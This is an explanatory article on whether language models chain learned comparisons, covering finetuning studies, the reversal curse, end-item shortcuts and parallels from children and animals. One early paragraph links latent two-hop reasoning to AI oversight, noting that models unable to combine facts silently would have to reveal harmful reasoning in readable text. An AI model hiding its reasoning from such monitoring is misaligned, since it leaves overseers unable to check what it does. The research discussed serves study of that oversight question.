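# Transitive inference in language models: why models trained on chained comparisons fail to combine them

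## What is a two-hop comparison, and what would count as making the inference?

Transitive inference means deriving a third comparison from two that share an item. If Ann is older than Bea and Bea is older than Cal, then Ann is older than Cal. Psychologists have studied this step for more than a century, in people and later in monkeys, pigeons, rats and fish. Researchers now test large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on the same problem. Large models that have learned each individual comparison often do badly on questions that require combining them, but some very small networks of the same general design learn the whole order from neighbouring pairs alone.

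The problem also matters for AI oversight. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ask whether a model can combine two facts without writing out its reasoning. If it could not, the long reasoning behind a seriously harmful act would probably have to appear in text that people can read. They warn against drawing that conclusion from two-fact questions alone, because the results vary considerably with the experimental set-up.

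### Seven people, six facts

Ann, Bea, Cal, Dee, Eli, Fay and Gus are seven people listed from oldest to youngest. An experimenter teaches a model six facts: Ann is older than Bea, Bea than Cal, Cal than Dee, Dee than Eli, Eli than Fay, and Fay than Gus. The model gets no birthdays or other comparisons. Seven is a common length for such lists. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) used it with monkeys and students, and *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it with small networks.

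No two of the seven people were born on the same day, so age puts them in a total order. For any two of them, one is older than the other. The relation is also transitive, which means that if x is older than y and y is older than z, then x is older than z. Many relations are not transitive. In football, for example, Leeds may beat Arsenal even though Arsenal beat Chelsea and Chelsea beat Leeds.

Reversal is a separate rule: if Ann is older than Bea, then Bea is younger than Ann. Finetuned language models often fail at it, so experimenters have to decide whether to teach both directions. Singh (2026) taught both in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland (2025) kept the two names of each pair in a fixed order during training and designed the task so that every transitive question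 also needed at least one reversal. A wrong answer in their test can therefore come from a failure to reverse, a failure to chain, or both.

Two people next to each other in the order form an adjacent pair. The symbolic distance between two people is the number of steps from one to the other. The seven people make 21 pairs, and the experimenter has taught only the six pairs in the top row.

| Symbolic distance (= facts needed) | Pairs | People in between |
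|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann–Bea, Bea–Cal, Cal–Dee, Dee–Eli, Eli–Fay, Fay–Gus | 0 |
| 2 | Ann–Cal, Bea–Dee, Cal–Eli, Dee–Fay, Eli–Gus | 1 |
| 3 | Ann–Dee, Bea–Eli, Cal–Fay, Dee–Gus | 2 |
| 4 | Ann–Eli, Bea–Fay, Cal–Gus | 3 |
| 5 | Ann–Fay, Bea–Gus | 4 |
| 6 | Ann–Gus | 5 |

A hop is one learned fact needed for the answer. Whether Bea is older than Dee is a two-hop comparison because the answer depends on how Bea compares with Cal and how Cal compares with Dee. Some papers instead count the people in between, as Han and McClelland do, so Han and McClelland's "1-hop" questions are two-hop comparisons here, and their "2-hop" questions are three-hop. All figures below use the count of facts.

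Ann and Gus are the end items. Ann is the older person in every comparison that includes her, and Gus is always the younger, so a model can answer any question about either of them by learning that pattern, without combining facts. Nine of the fifteen untaught pairs include Ann or Gus. This shortcut doesn't work for the other six (Bea–Dee, Cal–Eli, Dee–Fay, Bea–Eli, Cal–Fay and Bea–Fay), because each of the five people in the middle is the older in one taught fact and the younger in another.

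### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Most language models are transformers, which are long calculations with a great many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and further arithmetic transforms the result. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token.

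Training compares that forecast with the token that came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is zero if the probability was 1 and very large if the probability was close to 0. An optimiser then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over a very large body of text.

Finetuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of texts after the general first stage, called pretraining. Commercial developers also finetune their models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists refining models for specific tasks among the techniques behind a growing share of recent progress. To teach the six facts, an experimenter might write each one in thirty different wordings, as Balesni and colleagues did with their invented facts, and train the model until it gets them all right.

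The facts about Ann and the others are then in-weights knowledge. The prompt contains only the question, and whatever the model has retained of the six facts is in its parameters. For in-context knowledge, the experimenter leaves the weights unchanged and puts the six sentences in the prompt, above the question. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) makes the same distinction, since learning from context does not update the weights.

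The experimenter can also decide how much the model may write, wherever the facts are. With chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps ("Ann is older than Bea, Bea is older than Cal, so...") before it answers. In latent reasoning, it answers immediately, so any combining has to happen inside its layers. Balesni and colleagues enforce this by instructing the model to answer directly, with no text before or after the answer.

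*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a written token carries about 15 bits, while an internal state of 2,560 numbers carries about 40,960. Latent reasoning has far more capacity by this measure. But writing also helps, because once the model has written "Bea", the name is part of its input and the model can use all its layers again to find the next fact. Large models have the most trouble when the facts come from finetuning and they must answer immediately.

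### Three tasks that look alike

The label "two-hop" covers at least three different tasks. In our example they look like this.

- Chaining stored comparisons. The model has learned that Ann is older than Bea and that Bea is older than Cal. Is Ann older than Cal?
- Comparing stored values. The model has learned that Ann is 41 and that Cal is 33. Is Ann older than Cal?
- Following a bridge entity. The model has learned that Ann's teacher is Mrs Holt and that Mrs Holt's birth year is 1958. What is the birth year of Ann's teacher?

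Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, write all three as formal rules. Their rule for a bridge entity, which they call composition, is

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⟹ (h, r₁, r₂, t).

Here h is the entity in the question (Ann), r₁ and r₂ are the two relations (teacher, birth year), b is the bridge (Mrs Holt) and t is the answer. For the comparison of stored values, with e for an entity, a for an attribute such as age and v for its value, the rule is

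(e₁, a, v₁) and (e₂, a, v₂) and v₁ < v₂ ⟹ (a, e₁, e₂, <).

Transitivity needs no values at all:

(a, e₁, e₂, <) and (a, e₂, e₃, <) ⟹ (a, e₁, e₃, <).

A question comparing two stored ages names both people, so the model can look up each age independently. A question about when Ann's teacher was born doesn't name Mrs Holt, so the model has to identify her before it can look up her birth year. Chaining is similar because "Is Ann older than Cal?" doesn't mention Bea. When chaining, the model also has to choose the fact that leads in the right direction. Two taught facts mention Dee, one leading up to Cal and the other down to Eli, and only the one about Cal helps compare Dee with Bea.

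The tasks also differ in how often a guess is right. Random guessing gets half of all age comparisons right but almost never gets a birth year right, so a score of 55% would be strong evidence of composition in the teacher task and almost no evidence of it in the comparison task.

The labels describe what the experimenter taught and asked, not how the network arrives at its answer. Suppose that training on the six comparisons has given each person a position on an internal scale, with Ann at the top and Gus at the bottom. The network can then answer a question meant to require chaining by comparing two stored positions, and Bea plays no part in that comparison.

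### Why the six facts leave the answer open

It is tempting to think that a model which has learned the six facts properly must also have learned that Ann is older than Cal. The training objective implies nothing of the kind. If the experimenter trains on the six comparisons alone, the loss is

L = −(1/6) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log p₆],

where p₁ to p₆ are the probabilities that the model gives to the right answers for the six adjacent pairs. The sum has no term for Ann and Cal. Imagine one model that has memorised a table of six entries and guesses at everything else, and another that has arranged all seven people in order. Both answer the six training questions with near certainty. Both have a loss near zero.

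There are many alternatives to the true order besides the memorised table. Each of the fifteen untaught pairs has two possible answers, which makes 2¹⁵, or 32,768, complete sets of answers, even if the model never contradicts itself when the two names swap places. All of these sets fit the six facts, but exactly one is transitive.

Geerts and colleagues argue that transitive answers after training on adjacent pairs show what a model tends to learn, and that success "does not represent a capability per se". Failure doesn't show an inability either. Their small networks did not answer transitively from facts in the prompt when trained only on adjacent pairs, but networks of the same design did once training included distant pairs. When transitive and non-transitive solutions fit the training data equally well, something else must determine which one a model learns, such as a penalty on large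 weights or a tendency left over from earlier training.

This argument applies fully to a network that starts from random weights and sees arbitrary symbols, because it has no reason to treat the relation as transitive, like age, rather than non-transitive, like football results. It applies only partly to a large language model finetuned on English sentences, which has seen the words "older than" many times in pretraining. Given what those words mean, the six facts settle whether Ann is older than Cal, and a model that says no is wrong. But the finetuning loss still doesn't reward working out the answer, so the mistake is weak evidence about what similar models could learn under other training.

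### Children, animals and the distance effect

Psychologists studied a version of this problem decades earlier. Jean Piaget, the Swiss developmental psychologist, gave children two comparisons among three objects and concluded that they can make the inference from about age seven or eight. Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, suspected that younger children could also make the inference but forgot the comparisons.

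They added training on the comparisons until the children got at least 90% right, so that forgetting could not explain a failure, and they used five rods instead of three. With three rods, A is always the long one and C never is, so a child can answer from those labels alone. With five, the experimenter can ask about B and D, which have each been both the longer and the shorter rod and have never appeared together. Wright (2020) reports in *Towards a resolution of some outstanding issues in transitive research* that children as young as four got at least 78% of these questions right. Wright doubts that the five-rod task measures the same thing as Piaget's. His own experiments with children suggest that long training on five items leads them to use associative processing, while the three-item task leads them to reason analytically.

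The five-item design needs no language, so it was easy to use with animals. Brendan McGonigle and Margaret Chalmers rewarded squirrel monkeys for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The monkeys then chose B over D about as often as four-year-old children did. According to Jensen and colleagues, at least 20 species show some form of transitive inference.

Two patterns recur in these studies. Subjects do better on pairs that include an end item, and they do better or answer faster when the two items are further apart, which is called the distance effect. In *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task*, all four hens beat chance on the pair B–E, at distance 3, but only two did so on B–D and one on C–E, both at distance 2. The students Jensen and colleagues tested tended to respond faster at larger distances, but showed no distance effect in accuracy.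 If anything, they did slightly better on adjacent pairs than on pairs at distance 2.

The distance effect matters because step-by-step chaining predicts its opposite. Suppose a subject recalls each fact with probability p, needs d facts for a pair at distance d, and guesses whenever one is missing. The chance of a right answer is then (1 + pᵈ)/2. With p = 0.9, accuracy falls from 95% at distance 1 to about 91% at distance 2 and 77% at distance 6. Now suppose the subject has placed the seven people one unit apart on an internal line, and each position carries random (Gaussian) noise with a standard deviation of one unit. The noise will sometimes swap neighbours such as Ann and Bea but almost never Ann and Gus, so accuracy rises from 76% at distance 1 to 92% at distance 2 and more than 99.9% at distance 6.

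People can produce either pattern. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained 40 participants on one order of seven items. When the participants were tested on those items, accuracy rose with distance. When they were tested on new items, with the adjacent comparisons displayed, accuracy fell with distance and response times rose steeply. The same people seem to read answers directly from an order they know, but reason through the comparisons when the order is new.

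Researchers still disagree about what the animals are doing. Zentall's (2023) review, *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, favours simple associative strength, in which a history of reward leaves B slightly more attractive than D and the animal needs no idea of an order. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* reaches the same conclusion for bees. Pigeons' behaviour is harder to explain this way. Jensen and colleagues recount an experiment in which Olga Lazareva and Edward Wasserman gave pigeons hundreds of extra trials with D and E alone, always rewarding D. After this training, simulated associative learners lost or reversed their preference for B over D, but the pigeons kept theirs. So a distance effect is good evidence against chaining, but finding out what the subject does instead requires a further test.

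A language model's answer counts as transitive inference if it depends on the facts that connect the two people, whether or not the process deserves to be called logic. The model can chain those facts when asked, or use an ordering it built from them during training. If it says Ann is older only because it tends to call Ann the older one, it hasn't made the inference.

Wright describes a borderline case in which Robert Stromer and colleagues trained a five-year-old and two adults of similar mental age on two unrelated series of five items, then asked them to compare B from one series with D from the other. The participants chose B every time, although nothing they had learned connected the two items. Within either series, the same way of choosing would give the right answer on every pair, so a test with only right-or-wrong questions would never have revealed it.

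## How badly do finetuned language models chain the comparisons they have learned?

The most direct measurement comes from Han and McClelland, who taught people and finetuned language models the same facts and then asked them the same questions. The models remembered the facts better than the people did, but the people were much better at questions that went beyond those facts. This doesn't show that the models can't chain facts, because every chained question also required reversing a learned fact, and the models were also at chance when they only had to do the reversal. Fewer experiments have tested chaining without reversal, and their results are more favourable to the models but uneven.

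### The Chain Rank Task

Han and McClelland's experiment, the Chain Rank Task, ranks Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by an invented skill at chess. The three presidents take the first, third and fifth places in some order, and Einstein and Presley take the second and fourth, which makes twelve possible chains. One chain, from best to worst, is Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley, Roosevelt. People and models both know these names but have no record of how the five would do against each other.

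Most people would expect Einstein to rank above Presley, and a model trained on what people write would predict the same. Six of the chains match this expectation, and Han and McClelland call these the aligned condition. In the other six, the unaligned condition, Presley ranks above Einstein.

Learners see only the four pairs of neighbours, each in two true-or-false sentences, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein" and "Lincoln is worse than Einstein". Each pair's names keep the same order in these eight sentences. The test covers all ten pairs, with the names in both orders and with both "better" and "worse", which makes forty items. Eight of these are the learned sentences, eight are the same neighbours with the names swapped, and the other 24 require combining at least two facts.

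Han and McClelland recruited 72 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each person went through the eight sentences twenty times and saw the right answer after every response, with arithmetic problems in between. They received no feedback during the test. The researchers analysed only the 54 people who had got at least 80% right in the last four training rounds, so they compared the models with people who had learned the material.

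The three models were DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, all released between late 2023 and mid-2024. Han and McClelland finetuned each model five times on each of the twelve chains, for 75 passes through the sentences.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper alternative to adjusting every weight. A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

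W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A.

If W is 8,192 × 8,192, then B is 8,192 × r and A is r × 8,192. α sets the size of the correction. Han and McClelland chose r = 128 and α = 1 after trying a few settings. With r = 128, training adjusts about 2.1 million numbers for this matrix instead of 67 million. That is plenty for eight facts, but it restricts how training can change the model, and the results might differ with other settings or with full finetuning.

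### What the models and the people scored

By the end of training, every finetuned model got all eight learning items right. The people who passed the threshold averaged about 97% in their last rounds. They learned faster, taking about ten rounds to pass 90% accuracy, while the models took 35.

On the forty test items, people averaged 90% in the aligned condition and 86% in the unaligned one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models averaged 79% and 73%, a statistically reliable difference. People did well on every type of question, but the models did not, as the next table shows. Its second column gives Han and McClelland's labels, which count the people between the two being compared.

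| Type of test item | Original label | Number of items | Accuracy of finetuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sentence | Learned | 8 | At ceiling |
| Neighbours with the names swapped | Reverse | 8 | Chance |
| Two facts needed | 1-hop | 12 | Intermediate |
| Three facts needed | 2-hop | 8 | Intermediate |
| Four facts needed | 3-hop | 4 | Notably higher |

The overall averages overstate the models' accuracy on new items, because a fifth of the test repeats the training. If all forty items count equally, accuracy on the 32 new ones was about 73% in the aligned condition and 66% in the unaligned one. If the models also got exactly half of the reversed items right, their accuracy on the 24 transitive items was about 81% in the aligned condition and 71% in the unaligned one.

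The models did better on questions that need both a reversal and a chain than on questions that need only a reversal. That makes no sense if they answered the two-step questions by reversing and then chaining.

### Two failures in one score

In the example chain, a learner might see that Lincoln is better than Einstein and that Kennedy is worse than Einstein. To conclude that Lincoln is better than Kennedy, the learner has to reverse the second fact to "Einstein is better than Kennedy" and link it to the first. Every transitive item needs at least one such reversal, so each name must stay in the same position across the learning sentences. If Lincoln always comes first, so do Kennedy and Roosevelt, while Einstein and Presley always come second.

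Suppose a model reverses facts correctly with probability q, chains facts that are already the right way round with probability c, and guesses if either step fails. Its accuracy on a question that needs both steps is (1 + qc)/2. If q is zero, a model that chains perfectly scores 50%, the same as one that can't chain at all. Chance performance on the reversed items suggests that q was close to zero for these models, so we can't tell from their low scores on transitive items whether they were able to chain.

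Their better scores aren't evidence of chaining either, because a model could get high scores with a shortcut. It could memorize the eight sentences, learn that any sentence starting "Lincoln is better than" is true and any starting "Roosevelt is better than" is false, with the opposite answers for "worse", and guess everywhere else. This is the end-item shortcut, applied only when the name is in the position where the model learned it. Such a model would get 50% on reversed items, 67% on items that need two facts, 75% on those that need three and 100% on those that need four.

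Its total would be 75%. Only one transitive pair, Einstein and Presley, includes neither end item, and there the model could use its prior that Einstein plays better chess. This would raise its total to 80% in the aligned condition and lower it to 70% in the unaligned one. The real models scored 79% and 73%.

Han and McClelland didn't test for this rule, although they suggest that end items explain the high accuracy on the four-fact questions. The close match doesn't prove that the models followed the rule. But a model that never combines two facts could produce the reported averages, so they aren't evidence of chaining. Later experimenters can avoid this problem by leaving out questions about the two end items, as Russin and colleagues did when they trained transformers from scratch.

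The shortcut can't explain what people did, because they also got the reversed items right.

### People who made a list

After the test, Han and McClelland asked the participants to write down the ranking and to rate how much they had kept it in mind, which nobody had told them to do. They call those who answered "quite a bit" or "a great deal" rankers. Of the 54 participants, 29 were rankers while learning and 37 during the test, so at least eight became rankers along the way.

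Rankers scored about ten percentage points higher than non-rankers. Their advantage was largest on questions that needed two or three facts, and they took roughly the same time over every type of question. Non-rankers slowed down on reversed items and on questions that needed two or three facts, as one would expect of people who remember separate sentences and look for the relevant ones. But ranking may not have caused the higher scores, because the participants sorted themselves into these groups. Someone who remembers the sentences well will also find it easier to put the five names in order.

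Without finetuning, the same models were more accurate when the facts were in the prompt, but still less accurate than people. Each prompt held five rounds of learning items with their answers. On questions that needed two or three facts, the models were still affected by whether the chain agreed with their expectations about Einstein and Presley, even when they could write out their reasoning first.

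Han and McClelland also gave Llama 3.1 70B the whole order on one line, as A > B > C > D > E. It answered almost perfectly and wrote about the same amount of reasoning for every question. When they gave it only the sentences relevant to each question, its accuracy was somewhat lower but comparable to that of people, and its reasoning grew longer with the number of facts. The model could therefore use a ranking it was given, and it could work through separate facts once the relevant ones had been selected. Han and McClelland conclude that people, unlike the models, build such a ranking unprompted.

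### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues had already reported the failure on reversed items in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), where language models trained on "A is B" often failed to learn "B is A". They finetuned models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and the models could not then answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" The same problem appeared with facts about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it correctly named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

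Two other groups found the effect at about the same time, according to the primer *Out of context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues saw it in models they had pretrained from scratch on synthetic data. Roger Grosse and colleagues saw it using influence functions, which estimate how much each training text contributed to a particular answer.

The loss gives a simple reason to expect models to fail to reverse a statement, because training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A but not A after B. A person who understands the sentence learns both associations, but a model learns the second only if the weight update for the first also happens to make A more likely after B.

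The models in the Chain Rank Task had an easier task than Berglund's, because the question contained both names and they only had to answer true or false rather than produce a missing name. They still did no better than chance on average, so the failure is not limited to recalling a name from a description.

One later explanation is that models fail to reverse statements because "is" is ambiguous. It can state an identity, as in "Elvis is the King", or describe something, as in "the sky is blue", and only identities can be reversed. A model that has read many sentences of both kinds would have good reason not to reverse "is" automatically. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the Chain Rank Task also failed to reverse "better than", which has no such ambiguity.

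### Training only new words

The ambiguity argument comes from an early preprint of *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025). The study removes familiar words from the problem by adding new tokens to existing models and training only those tokens. Out-of-context reasoning means reasoning with knowledge stored in a model's weights. In a talk titled *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, the speaker described the basic experiment as finetuning a model on two facts in separate documents, then asking a question that needs both. He thought it was still partly open how well models could do this.

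Shaki and colleagues call their method out-of-context representation learning. They invented ten tokens and trained the embedding of each, which is the list of numbers the model starts from for that token, on statements such as a < b. They kept all the other weights fixed. In Llama-3-8B, one of the two models they used, an embedding has 4,096 numbers, so they trained about 41,000 numbers in a model with eight billion.

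The method has two advantages over the Chain Rank Task. The new tokens have no prior associations, so nothing like Einstein's reputation can interfere. And inferring a < c from a < b and b < c requires no reversal, because all three statements express the relation in the same direction.

The preprint has detailed results for two training sets. The minimal set contains only the facts that the rule under test requires, which for transitivity means true statements about neighbours. After this training, Llama-3-8B accepted between 97% and 99% of the correct transitive statements at every distance from two to nine, but the baseline for this test is 100%. Because the model had seen only true statements, it learned to answer "true" to almost everything. It rejected only 1% of statements that reversed the two items and 9% of statements that an item was less than itself.

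The richer set, which the researchers call illustrative, adds examples of the relation's other properties, so the model also sees false statements. The baseline for transitivity is then 50%. The next table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical model that is always right about the two end items and guesses at random on every other pair.

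| Facts needed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61% | 55% | 61% | 65% | 65% | 76% | 90% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 58% | 52% | 58% | 65% | 64% | 75% | 94% |
| End items right, coin toss otherwise | 63% | 64% | 67% | 70% | 75% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

Both models show a distance effect, meaning they are more accurate when the numbers are farther apart, which is the opposite of what chaining predicts. At short distances they are barely above chance, and some results (three facts for Llama, and two, four and five for Mistral) are not statistically distinguishable from chance. The researchers suggested that the models compare numbers imprecisely, with noise mattering less as the numbers move apart.

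But the imaginary model in the last row also shows a distance effect, and it beats both real models at every distance. Among ten items, every pair at distance eight or nine includes an end item, compared with a quarter of the pairs at distance two. Telling a fuzzy number line from the end-item shortcut would require separate scores for pairs that contain no end item.

The same experiments gave mixed results on reversal. For equality, where a = b implies b = a, Llama got 75% of reversed statements right after the minimal training and Mistral got 65%, against a baseline of 50%. The researchers took this to support their view that the reversal curse comes from the word "is". With the richer training set, Llama stayed above chance on equality, but Mistral fell from 48% to 40% as the items moved further apart.

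The results for "less than" are worse. After the richer training, Llama rejected reversed statements about neighbours only 12% of the time, below the baseline of 18%, and would accept both a < b and b < a. Its accuracy on reversed statements rose with the distance between the items, reaching 97% for the two ends of the order. New tokens and an unambiguous symbol did not eliminate the problem, at least for items close together.

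Equality is also a useful comparison because equal items have no order, so a number line can't help with them. After the richer training, Llama's accuracy on chains of equalities fell from 57% with two facts to 55% with three and 45% with four. A model that chained facts unreliably would probably show this decline, although all three figures are close to chance.

The researchers also examined the new embeddings after training by projecting them onto the two directions in which they differed most. Llama's ten tokens lay in order along a curve, much as its embeddings for ordinary numbers do. This suggests that training had fitted the new tokens into a structure the model already used for numbers. But the pattern appeared only after averaging ten training runs, and the training set in this version of the experiment also included the transitive comparisons. The result therefore shows how the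 model can store an order, but not that it worked the order out from comparisons between neighbours.

The published version reaches more careful conclusions than the preprint. In the preprint, Shaki and colleagues stressed that their method improved generalisation on most tasks. In the published version, they report that the models mostly beat chance, so asking a question in several wordings can extract the right answer, but that the models don't reason consistently on every query. They also conclude that the core of the reasoning happens during training, not when the model answers.

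That conclusion fits the method, because training changed only the embeddings. Anything the model learned from the new facts had to be stored there before anyone asked a question. Training on a < b and b < c can put the embeddings of a, b and c in order, and the fixed part of the model can then compare a with c much as it compares 3 with 7. This would still count as transitive inference, even though the model never looks up b.

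### Orders taught in both directions

Another way to remove the confound is to teach each comparison in both directions. Cheng and Lippl (2026) do this in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*. Whenever their training data include the fact that one item ranks above another, they also include the same fact with the items swapped. Pretrained language models that they finetuned on ordered relations of this kind generalised according to the transitive rule. This is the strongest evidence that finetuning on separate comparisons can produce a usable order. Small transformers trained from scratch can learn one too. The network that Geerts and colleagues trained only on neighbouring pairs was better than chance at every distance.

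Cheng and Lippl were mainly interested in a harder task, in which the order contains an exception. For example, a model might learn that A ranks above B, B above C, and so on down to G, but also that E ranks above C, so that C, D and E form a loop. The rest of the order is intact, and they argue that a sensible learner should still place B above F.

They analysed this task mathematically for a simple kind of learner, kernel ridge regression, which fits the training answers while keeping its weights small. The solution has two parts. One part gives each item a rank and compares the ranks of the two items in the question. The other is a memory for particular training pairs, which lets the learner store the exception. For a pair it has never seen, only the ranks matter:

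f(j, k) = r(j) − r(k),

where a positive result means that item j ranks above item k.

The exception disturbs these ranks. The learner typically ranks the items within the loop in the wrong order, with E above C. The items before the loop stay in the right order among themselves, and so do the items after it, but the two groups can swap places, so the learner may place F above B. How easily this happens depends on how the learner represents a pair, especially how far it treats the pair as one unit instead of two items, and on how strongly training penalises large weights.

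Cheng and Lippl report that finetuned language models make the kinds of systematic mistakes that this theory predicts. These mistakes are also evidence of how the models reach their correct answers. A model that chained the facts would place B above F, because B ranks above C, C above D, D above E and E above F, and no sequence of learned facts leads from F back up to B. A model that compares stored ranks can get the same question wrong, because one exception in the middle of the order has shifted the ranks on either side.

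## How much can a model score without making the inference?

Suppose a model has learned the six facts about Ann and the others, but answers all other comparisons with the end-item shortcut. It gets the nine untaught pairs with Ann or Gus right and guesses on the other six, getting three right on average. Its average score on the untaught pairs is therefore 12 out of 15, or 80%, without combining any two facts.

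Other shortcuts can do as well or better. Most are easy to control for, but a control that blocks one shortcut often doesn't block another.

### The end-item rule

An order of n items has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 untaught pairs if the experimenter teaches only neighbours. Of these, (n − 3)(n − 4)/2 are interior pairs, which contain neither end item. A model that is always right about the end items and guesses elsewhere has an expected score of

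1 − ½ × (n − 3)(n − 4) / [(n − 1)(n − 2)].

| Items in the order | Untaught pairs | Interior pairs among them | Expected score on all untaught pairs | Expected score on two-hop pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 92% | 83% |
| 7 | 15 | 6 | 80% | 70% |
| 9 | 28 | 15 | 73% | 64% |
| 11 | 45 | 28 | 69% | 61% |

Short chains are the worst test of inference. With only Ann, Bea and Cal, the textbook form of the problem, the rule always gives the right answer. An experimenter could finetune a model on a thousand separate trios, see it answer all thousand two-hop questions correctly, and still have no evidence that it made an inference. Adding a fourth person doesn't help, because every untaught pair still includes someone at one end of the chain.

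A test needs at least five items to include an untrained pair that contains neither end item. With five items, A to E, the only such pair is B and D. *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* describes this as the crucial pair in animal research, because the animal has been rewarded equally often for choosing B and D. The rewards are equal only if each training pair appears equally often.

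One pair is weak evidence, though, because a model with a fixed but arbitrary preference between B and D has a 50% chance of being right. Rephrasing the question mostly measures the same preference again. The experimenter needs many separate chains, with the items assigned to their places at random. With twelve chains, a model that guessed would get the crucial pair right in ten or more of them in only about 2% of experiments.

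Longer orders have more interior pairs, but an overall average still hides a model's accuracy on them. With seven items, as with ten, the end-item rule produces an apparent distance effect, scoring 70% at distance 2, 75% at distance 3, 83% at distance 4 and 100% beyond that. Geerts and colleagues trained a small network on neighbouring pairs. It beat chance at every distance, improved with distance and did especially well on pairs with an end item. The rule alone would produce all three results, so they don't show that the network had put the five middle items in order.

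The remedy is to report interior pairs separately. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* counted only B–D, B–E and C–E as tests of inference. It used pairs with an end item as controls, to check that the hens had learned which items always or never brought a reward.

Another remedy is to leave the end items out of the questions. Russin and colleagues gave language models eleven items in the prompt, linked by ten facts, and analysed only questions about the innermost seven. This works because the outer items still appear in the facts, so even the highest of the seven loses to another item. If an experimenter also drops the outer items from the training facts, the next two items become the ends. In one experiment with small networks finetuned on a seven-item order, Russin and colleagues instead scored pairs with an end item separately from pairs among the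 middle five.

### Prior knowledge of the items

If an experimenter teaches a model that China has more people than Brazil and Brazil more than Chad, a right answer about China and Chad isn't evidence of inference, because the model already knew it. Invented names remove most of this problem. With real names, the experimenter can compare the model's scores on the true order with its scores on the same order reversed or shuffled. A model that relies only on perfect prior knowledge scores 100% on the true order, 0% on the reversed order, and 50% on a shuffled order in which half the answers are true.

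Russin and colleagues ran this control on 22 open-weight language models and five real rankings, such as countries by population and animals by body mass. They put the facts in the prompt and instructed the models to use nothing else. When the models answered immediately, they were more accurate with the matching order than with the reversed one in 81 of the 110 combinations of model and ranking. Models also had more trouble with the reversed order where their prior knowledge was stronger. When people were asked which of two animals was heavier according to eight statements, they also made more mistakes if the statements shuffled the real order, particularly on pairs where the statements contradicted it.

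Prior knowledge can help a model choose correctly even when it doesn't know the answer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to compare pairs of rivers, cities, mountains and other things, and separately asked for each item's length, population or height. Comparing those numbers gave more accurate answers than the models gave when asked to compare the items directly. This was partly because the models tended to pick the better-known item, which is often correct because people hear more about large cities than small ones.

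To measure each cue separately, Lehmann and colleagues built a test in which the cues could not help each other. They sorted the questions by four yes-or-no features:

- whether the larger item was also the more popular;
- whether it came first in the question;
- whether its name was closer in meaning to words such as "longest";
- whether the model's own numbers put the pair in the right order.

They then drew the same number of questions from each of the sixteen combinations. In this balanced set, the models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more popular one. The association with words like "longest" mattered less. Having the right numbers mattered more in larger models, where it made a right answer about 1.5 times as likely.

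### Habits of answering

The strongest cue in Lehmann's test was the order of the two names. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. Invented names don't remove this bias. To control for it, Lehmann and colleagues asked every question with the names in both orders, using three wordings that asked for the higher item and three that asked for the lower.

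True-or-false questions invite another habit, which is to copy the proportion of "true" answers in training. Suppose a model says "true" with probability t whatever the statement, and a share s of the test statements are true. Its expected accuracy is

ts + (1 − t)(1 − s).

A model that always says "true" scores 100% if all the test statements are true. Llama-3-8B came close to this after Shaki and colleagues trained it on true statements alone. If half the test statements are true, the formula gives 50% for every value of t. The balance has to hold within each wording and each order of names, or the model can learn, for example, that sentences with "younger" are usually false. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false statements also helps, because 98% on one and 2% on the other average to 50%, which can look like guessing.

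The guessing rate isn't always obvious. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test made of seven short sentences: three give people's birth years, three state that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last is a question about someone's birth year. A model can score 33.3% by picking one of the three years at random. The study's models had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens, and none reliably did better. Someone who assumed that a birth year can't be guessed would have concluded that the models could solve a third of the problems.

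### Words that give the answer away

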